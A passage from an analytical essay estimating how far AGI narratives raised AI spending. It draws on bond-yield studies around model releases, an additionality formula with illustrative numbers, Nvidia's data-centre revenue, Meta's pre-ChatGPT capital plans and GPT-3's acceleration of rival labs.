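Uncertainty can also hold interest rates down, because people save as a precaution. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) assume that the largest technology companies invest only where they expect profits to cover the cost, then work out the productivity gain that would justify the companies' capital spending plans up to 2027. In their model, long-term growth averages about 7% a year, yet the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point. Normal-looking rates could therefore coexist with expectations of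 rapid growth, at least for growth well short of 30%. But the calculation cannot distinguish a company that expects a boom from one that invests because its rivals do.

The link between extinction and interest rates has the least direct support. Chow and colleagues found almost no market data on it and relied on evidence about individuals. For instance, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. This suggests that people who expect shorter lives invest less in the future, but it is weak evidence of how a whole market would react to a threat that most people have never thought about.

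### Bond yields around model releases

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, examined how US government bond yields changed around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer gets at the current price. If a release persuaded investors that transformative AI was closer, yields should have risen. Instead, average yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points and stayed lower for at least 15 trading days.

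Andrews and Farboodi expected unusually large movements in both directions, because some models would impress investors and others would disappoint them. The movements were of ordinary size but mostly downward.

The July 2026 version of the study, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. It works as follows:

1. Andrews and Farboodi add up the changes in yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it, allowing for overlaps between releases. They repeat this with 30 days on each side.
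2. They sort the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. Around 17 releases, the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier. Around the other 13, it moved later.
3. They repeat the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years, to see how often chance alone gives such a result.

Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases that seemed to bring AGI closer. After a correction for the number of bonds tested, a result that extreme would occur by chance about 0.7% of the time in the shorter window and 4% in the longer one. The other 13 releases had no detectable effect.

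#### What the fall might mean

Under a simple economic model, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Over 30 releases that adds up to about 1.5 points, which is implausibly large, and it would be odd for good news about AI to make people expect a poorer future. Under the same model, the result could instead mean that investors came to see both extinction and a world without scarcity as less likely, but that would be an equally odd response to faster progress.

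Andrews and Farboodi therefore discuss other explanations:

- AI may enrich people who own shares while threatening the wages of those who hold safe bonds, who then save more.
- The gains may go to wealthy households, which save much of their income and buy bonds with it.
- Faster growth may make the US government more likely to repay its debts. The price of insurance against a US default hardly moved, though, which counts against this.

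The first explanation comes from the economist Caleb Maresca, who had earlier reached the opposite conclusion. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that compete for wealth before the technology arrives, because wealth will determine how much automated labour each controls. In the model, interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%. Whether expectations of AI raise or lower rates thus depends on who is expected to benefit.

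There are also reasons to doubt that the releases caused the fall in yields. GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, and bond investors had plenty of other news to react to. Removing any one release leaves the pattern much the same, but removing some combinations of two or three makes it statistically insignificant. Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's share price had moved unusually by the end of the window, which would be surprising if the releases carried important news about AI. A related study by Daniel Björkegren found that yields rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

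Readers have drawn opposite conclusions. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answers its title with "No". In an October 2025 commentary, Andrews and Farboodi wrote that investors seemed unconvinced that AI would bring sustained or widespread growth. By July 2026 they had concluded that investors take the possibility of economy-wide effects seriously. Investors can take a possibility seriously without expecting it, so these readings conflict less than they seem. Only 14 of the 30 dates fall before 2025, and none before ChatGPT's release, so the study provides no evidence about why anyone funded AI between 2012 and late 2022.

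### Believers in a sceptical market

A bond price roughly reflects the views of all investors, weighted by their wealth. Suppose investors with 1% of the wealth gave transformative AI a 45% chance by 2043, and everyone else gave it none. On Chow and colleagues' figures, the believers alone would want a rate 3 percentage points higher, but the market rate would barely change:

1% × 3 percentage points = 0.03 percentage points

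The labs did not need more than a small minority. The largest known deals for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI up to the end of 2024 total $42.9 billion, while private investors held about $17 trillion of US government debt:

$42.9 billion ÷ $17 trillion ≈ 0.25%

A private start-up needs only a few willing backers, and people who think its plans absurd usually can't bet against it. In the bond market, sceptics and believers trade the same asset. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has written that he bet against 30-year US government bonds, but one person's trade doesn't visibly move the price. Some believers may also avoid the bet because they couldn't collect their winnings if AI suddenly killed everyone.

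Halperin says people in San Francisco are moving tens of billions of dollars, and their own careers, because of beliefs about AI that financial markets do not share.

Buying a stake in a lab does not prove that the buyer expects AGI, either. An investor who sees a 3% chance of getting back 100 times the investment, and otherwise expects to lose it all, would still triple the money on average.

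## From a spending share to the effect of AGI narratives

The AGI narrative is the claim that AGI is achievable and momentous, whether people make it as a promise or as a warning. Its effect on spending is the difference between what people spent on AI and what they would have spent if nobody had made that claim. The effect could be smaller than the AGI-oriented labs' share of spending, because some investors would have backed the labs anyway. It could be larger if OpenAI's success made Google and Microsoft spend more.

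Economists face the same problem when they evaluate public spending. In research for the UK government (2023) on support for housing, "additionality" means the extent to which an intervention makes something happen at all, on a larger scale, or earlier. To estimate it, economists subtract deadweight (what would have happened anyway) and displacement (activity that only moved from somewhere else).

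### A formula for the effect

The same approach works for AI spending, with six quantities:

- T is total AI spending in a year.
- a is the AGI-oriented labs' share of T.
- n is the part of the labs' money that nobody would have given them without the narrative.
- d is the part of that narrative-dependent money that would have gone to applied machine learning instead.
- k is the extra spending by rivals outside the labs for each narrative-dependent dollar.
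- m is the part of applied spending that the narrative moved directly, for instance when a bank buys AI software because its managers have read that AGI is near.

Net effect = T × [a × n × (1 − d + k) + (1 − a) × m]

Each narrative-dependent dollar counts as 1, minus d for the money that would have reached AI anyway, plus k for rivals' response.

Suppose T is $150 billion, a is 25% and m is zero. The values of T and a are close to the figures for private investment in 2024, but the values of n, d and k below are invented to illustrate the formula.

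- Low case: $150 billion × 0.25 × 0.2 × (1 − 0.5 + 0) ≈ $4 billion
- High case: $150 billion × 0.25 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.3 + 2) = $81 billion

The labs receive a quarter of the money in both cases, but the narrative accounts for 2.5% of all AI spending in the first and 54% in the second. The table shows other combinations.

| n | d | k | m | Net effect | Share of T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | $0 | 0% |
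| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | $3.75 billion | 2.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | $15 billion | 10% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | $18.75 billion | 12.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | $21 billion | 14% |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | $81 billion | 54% |

In the first row, the narrative redirects to the labs $30 billion that would otherwise have gone to applied machine learning, so total spending doesn't change. In the third row, the narrative influences few of the labs' investors but a tenth of everyone else's spending, which is enough to quadruple the low case.

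Better data on the labs' share would narrow the estimated effect only slightly. In investment databases, generative AI's share of AI investment in 2024 ranges from 23% to 51%, and using the higher figure instead of the lower one multiplies the effect by 2.2. Changing n, d and k from the low case to the high case multiplies it by nearly 22.

The extra spending can't exceed what rivals actually spent, so k has a limit. When m is zero, that limit is (1 − a) ÷ (a × n), which is 3.75 in the high case.

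T must also cover the kind of spending that k describes. Google funded its response to ChatGPT largely from its own budget, which private investment totals exclude. Anyone who wants to include that spending needs to use a larger T and measure a against the same total.

### Spending after ChatGPT

The strongest evidence that one lab led others to spend comes from chip sales after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Epoch AI credits OpenAI with starting the AI boom and reports that Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold in 2023. OpenAI used only about 8% of the world's running AI computing capacity at the end of 2024.

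Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2024 Results* shows how sudden the change was. Data-centre revenue was $3.6 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2023 and $18.4 billion in the same quarter a year later. Annual revenue from data centres roughly tripled, from $15.0 billion in fiscal 2023 to $47.5 billion in fiscal 2024. Sales had not been climbing during fiscal 2023, when they averaged about $3.75 billion a quarter.

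If the whole $32.5 billion annual increase were a response to OpenAI, k would be huge. OpenAI expected to spend about $505 million on computing, data and staff in 2022. Even if all of that depended on the narrative:

$32.5 billion ÷ $505 million ≈ 64

Such a ratio can't hold for the labs' later spending, which ran to billions of dollars a year. One product changed many companies' plans at once, and OpenAI's further spending can't have had the same effect per dollar. An average k for 2012 to 2024 would be far lower.

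ChatGPT also wasn't the only reason for the increase. Nvidia was delivering a new generation of chips, including the H100. Nvidia attributes the growth to demand for recommendation engines as well as large language models, and mentions customers in the car, finance and healthcare industries. Some of the extra money went to higher profits. Nvidia's total revenue rose by $33.9 billion, but the cost of what it sold rose by only about $5 billion.

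#### A $10 billion estimate

Paul Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT. His essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) started an argument on the forum LessWrong about how much AI investment ChatGPT had caused. One commenter estimated $10 billion, as follows:

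1. Total AI investment in 2023, including spending inside companies, was $200 billion to $500 billion.
2. Such investment varies by about 50% from year to year, and products like ChatGPT explain half of the variation. That makes $50 billion to $125 billion.
3. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of that amount.

Christiano was willing to accept the figure for such a broad total. The figure is only 2% to 5% of that total. He guessed that AGI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. He also pointed out that many causes can have effects this large. If a hundred independent causes each moved investment up or down by $10 billion, the total would typically swing by only $100 billion, because many of the movements would cancel out.

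If we use $10 billion instead of Nvidia's $32.5 billion, k is about 20. Every step in the commenter's estimate is a guess, so the estimate is useful mainly as a plausible figure well below the full rise in chip sales.

#### Fear of rivals and proof of demand

ChatGPT could have made other companies spend more by threatening their business. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) describes cloud companies' capital spending as "partly defensive", because a company that doesn't invest may lose business customers and partnerships with AI developers. *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans* (2026) describes a model in which competition leads firms to spend more on AI than is efficient to stay ahead of each other. The model explains how k could be above zero but doesn't measure it.

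The other possibility is that companies learned from ChatGPT how many customers they could win. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. A company that saw this and built its own chatbot was responding to evidence of demand, even if it did not fear OpenAI.

Neither response requires a belief in AGI. They count as effects of the narrative only if OpenAI would not have built ChatGPT without it, so the case for a large k depends on how much OpenAI's founders and early backers needed the narrative.

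Apple's behaviour suggests that the pressure was uneven. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft greatly increased their AI-related capital spending from 2023, while Apple did not make a comparable increase. Apple doesn't rent out cloud computing, so it had fewer customers to lose. The other four companies' total capital spending fell by about 6% in 2023, which means much of the early money for AI probably came from cuts elsewhere in their budgets.

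#### Meta's plans before ChatGPT

Meta is a useful test because it announced its plans for 2023 just before ChatGPT appeared. On 26 October 2022, Meta (2022) forecast capital spending of $34–39 billion for 2023, up from $32–33 billion in 2022. It attributed "substantially all" of the growth to AI capacity, which it was expanding even though its revenue had fallen by 4% over the previous year.

In the 2024 interview *Mark Zuckerberg*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked how Meta had known to buy H100s in 2022. Zuckerberg answered that the company was trying to catch up with TikTok. Instagram and Facebook had mostly ranked posts from accounts a user already followed, so the recommender system chose from thousands of items. Choosing from everyone's posts raised that to hundreds of millions, and Meta didn't have enough chips. Zuckerberg decided to order twice as many as the recommender systems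 needed, in case something else came along.

He gave this account later, but the forecast from October 2022 supports it and can't have been a reaction to ChatGPT. Some of Nvidia's sales in 2023 therefore came from competition in short videos. Meta received an estimated 150,000 H100s that year. If it had ordered them all before ChatGPT's release, at an assumed price of $25,000 each, they would account for $3.75 billion, or 12%, of the rise in Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

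Meta spent $28.1 billion in 2023, at least $5.9 billion less than it had forecast. In its first year, ChatGPT evidently didn't push Meta's total above the forecast, although the company may have moved money towards AI within the smaller total.

Zuckerberg told Patel that Meta set up a generative AI group after ChatGPT and the new image generators appeared. At first, he said, it wasn't clear that assistants and customer-service tools would need AGI. The company later concluded that they would, because a rival that solved reasoning would make Meta's chatbot look "lame", and it increased its investment. On this account, Meta adopted the goal of AGI to protect its products, so its later spending belongs under k more than under n.

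### What the labs took from applied work

The formula follows money outwards from the narrative, but much of what the labs used came from people with other aims.

Sales of graphics cards to gamers paid for much of the early development of the chips. AlexNet ran on consumer graphics cards, and gaming still brought Nvidia $9.1 billion in the year to January 2023, a third of its revenue. OpenAI could rent chips for GPT-3 because gamers and other customers had supported the chip industry for decades.

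Google developed the Transformer and tested it on translation. Christiano notes that the people who introduced it were ordinary language researchers. OpenAI contributed by training Transformers to predict huge amounts of text before adapting them to particular tasks, and he says this work had no connection with AI safety either.

Software moved in both directions. Ben Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (2022) studies how other developers came to build models like GPT-3. OpenAI didn't release the software it had used to train the model across many chips, but Nvidia released a free package for this, Megatron-LM, which had started from the design of OpenAI's earlier model GPT-2. Meta, the Israeli company AI21 Labs and the volunteer group EleutherAI all built on Megatron-LM. Most of them also used DeepSpeed, a similar package from Microsoft, while DeepMind trained its language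 models with software from Google.

Nvidia and Microsoft gave these packages away, but companies that wanted to use them at scale needed chips or a cloud service. CoreWeave also had a commercial reason to give free computing to EleutherAI, whose researchers had no product to sell. It wanted to test its machines and learn what training large models required.

None of this changes how much money the AGI narrative moved, but it affects how much that money could achieve on its own. It also makes a very long delay without the narrative less likely, because Google, Nvidia and Microsoft already had most of the parts.

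### Three accounts of a world without the narrative

Disagreements about the effect of AGI narratives are usually about timing. Some people think the narratives brought spending forward. Others think commercial returns would have produced the same spending anyway. Still others think that without them, investment would have started later and then caught up quickly.

The table gives an invented example, in billions of dollars. The first row shows what happened, and each of the other rows shows what would have happened without the AGI narrative under one of the accounts.

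| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual spending | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 310 |
| Brought forward by a year | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 155 |
| Commercial returns were enough | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 310 |
| Late start, then rapid catch-up | 5 | 5 | 10 | 60 | 200 | 280 |

In year 3, the narrative has a large effect under both the first and third accounts, $20 billion and $30 billion respectively. By year 5, the effect is $80 billion under the first but minus $40 billion under the third, where the delayed boom has overtaken the real one. A correct calculation for a single year can therefore be misleading about the long-run effect.

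#### The narrative brought spending forward

GPT-3 is the best-studied case. Cottier estimates that it appeared 11 months earlier than experts would have expected (90% confidence interval 5 to 17 months), from a weighted average of three methods:

- The average trend in training computation pointed to June 2022, 25 months after GPT-3's actual publication. This has a weight of 30%.
- Adjusting the trend for the fact that the largest models are usually well above it gives a delay of only 2 months, with a weight of 50%.
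- A researcher at a safety-focused lab suggested about 12 months, with a weight of 20%.

(0.3 × 25) + (0.5 × 2) + (0.2 × 12) ≈ 11 months

The three answers differ so much that the result depends heavily on the weights. Cottier thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI was willing and able to spend more on computing, and that its willingness set it apart from Google. Such willingness fits a lab whose leaders saw larger models as a route to AGI.

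Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 sped up language-model work at Google and DeepMind by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told him that the lab had already begun work on larger models but that GPT-3 gave this work "an organizational push". Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* finds that DeepMind produced a better model seven months after GPT-3's publication. Meta completed an openly available copy of GPT-3, OPT-175B, after 23 months.

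A delay can be turned into a spending effect if the growth rate is known. If a six-month delay had shifted the whole 2.4-fold yearly growth in the cost of the largest training runs, spending on them in any given year would have been lower by:

1 − 1 ÷ 2.4^0.5 ≈ 35%

Using the ends of Cottier's interval instead gives 7% for one month and 73% for 18 months. These percentages apply only to the largest training runs at the companies that GPT-3 influenced, not to recommender systems or self-driving cars. They also measure the effect of GPT-3, which is the effect of the AGI narrative only if OpenAI needed that narrative to build GPT-3.

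The blogger henryaj goes further and writes that it isn't obvious anyone else wanted to spend millions on training language models. Nvidia and Google both trained record-setting language models in 2019, which partly contradicts this. But GPT-3 used more than nine times as much computation as Google's model, so OpenAI did make an unusually large jump.

#### Commercial returns were enough

If technologies appear soon after they become possible, as Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil argue, then n is low over any long period. Larger models made better products, computing was getting cheaper, and companies such as Google and Microsoft could pay for the next increase in model size out of profits. A modest improvement in sales was enough to justify each increase, whatever the companies believed about AGI.

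Meta's purchases of AI chips for its feeds are good evidence for the commercial account, because they show a large company buying chips for an ordinary business reason before ChatGPT. But recommender systems are only one kind of AI spending. Meta's main language model in 2022 was an explicit attempt to reproduce OpenAI's, which is evidence that an AGI-oriented lab influenced Meta's spending on language models.

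Hindsight also makes this account look stronger than it did at the time, because people who now consider the investment inevitable have seen GPT-3's success, which made it look safe. Gwern's *Scaling hypothesis revisited* describes how opinion changed in the two years or so after GPT-3. Researchers first hurried to explain that they had expected its success. Later, people treated the benefits of larger models as "boringly obvious", and Google Brain and DeepMind made scaling a priority.

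#### A late start and a rapid catch-up

If nobody had taken AGI seriously, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had never existed, language models might have appeared as a minor cloud service for customer support and paperwork. Companies would have been slower to notice that much larger models worked much better, and the big training runs would have started years later.

Once they did notice, spending could have risen faster than it really did. Better chips would have been waiting for them. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective a year, so a training run two years later would cost:

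1 ÷ 1.3² ≈ 59% of the original price

Google and Microsoft would also have had cash and existing customers. Some people who hold this view think the later boom would have been more dangerous, because companies would have paid less attention to safety before it began.

This is a thought experiment, with no evidence for its dates. It also assumes that chips would have improved at about the same rate without the AI boom. Demand from AI developers helped pay for better chips, so a late start might have left the hardware further behind. The thought experiment is useful mainly for showing that an early effect on spending need not be permanent.

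### Promises and warnings

A promise that AGI will make its owners rich attracts money. A warning that AGI may kill everyone could discourage investors or lead to laws that stop the work, but it can also attract money if people decide that a careful organisation should build AGI before a careless one does.

The second effect helped create the main labs. The blogger Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that supporters of AI safety started the best AI companies for safety reasons, and he mentions DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. The essay in Salon that accuses the labs' founders of fuelling the boom relies on much the same history. The writers have very different sympathies, so their agreement on this history is some evidence for it.

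Donations prompted by warnings paid for much less of the labs' later growth, at least directly. Contributions to OpenAI's non-profit from 2016 to 2020 came to roughly 1% of what Microsoft invested in OpenAI. Even if fear motivated every donor, the donations mattered mainly because they allowed the lab to exist and later attract commercial money. The effect of warnings therefore depends on whether, without OpenAI, Microsoft would have backed another lab or done the same research itself.

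Warnings also restrained the labs in some ways. OpenAI kept the GPT-3 model private, partly to stop others from misusing it. But it published the paper, which some researchers who worried about AI considered the greater risk because it showed other developers what large amounts of computing could achieve. Anthropic had a version of Claude before ChatGPT came out but offered it only as a private preview. If Anthropic held it back out of caution, warnings delayed the kind of public success that set off the spending in 2023.

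Adding separate estimates of the two effects would double-count the money that needed both. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of a lab's money depended only on promises, 10% depended only on warnings, and 20% needed both. The lab would lose 50% of its money without the promises and 30% without the warnings. Those losses add up to 80%, but without either the lab would lose only 60%. OpenAI's founding probably depended on both, since its founders expected AGI to be hugely valuable and feared that Google would control it.

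### Observations that could settle the question

Companies that dismissed AGI before 2022 are the most useful comparison. If they increased spending on large language models as fast as the AGI-oriented labs did, commercial returns were probably enough to motivate that spending. If they increased it only after GPT-3 or ChatGPT, the labs induced the increase. Figures for total AI spending aren't detailed enough for this test, because a company could have been buying chips for advertising all along and started working on language models only after a rival succeeded.

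Budgets that companies approved before 30 November 2022 would help measure k. Meta's forecast is one example, but it covers all capital spending. Researchers could compare a plan that listed chips for language models separately with what the company later bought. Internal documents about a purchase might also record whether managers expected sales, feared a competitor or wanted AGI.

Expected profits offer another test. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* gives a simple condition for an AI investment to pay for itself:

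yearly AI revenue ≥ (capital spending ÷ useful life) + running costs + (cost of capital × money invested)

Suppose a data centre costs $100 billion to build, lasts five years and costs $10 billion a year to run, and the company's cost of capital is 10%. It needs $40 billion of revenue a year to cover $20 billion of depreciation, $10 billion of running costs and $10 billion for capital. A company that expected $40 billion a year from its customers had a sufficient commercial reason to build. If it expected only $25 billion and built anyway, something else must explain the decision, such as a wish to keep customers away from a rival or a belief in much larger gains later. The calculation has to use the revenue managers expected when they approved the spending, because actual revenue may have differed.

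It is harder to tell a lasting effect from a late start followed by rapid catch-up, because that requires evidence about how fast latecomers can grow. By the end of 2024, xAI had about as much computing power as Anthropic, which was two years older. That shows how quickly money can make up for a late start. But xAI could copy methods that others had already tested, and its founder had warned about AGI for a decade, so its growth is weak evidence of how fast companies would have grown without either advantage.
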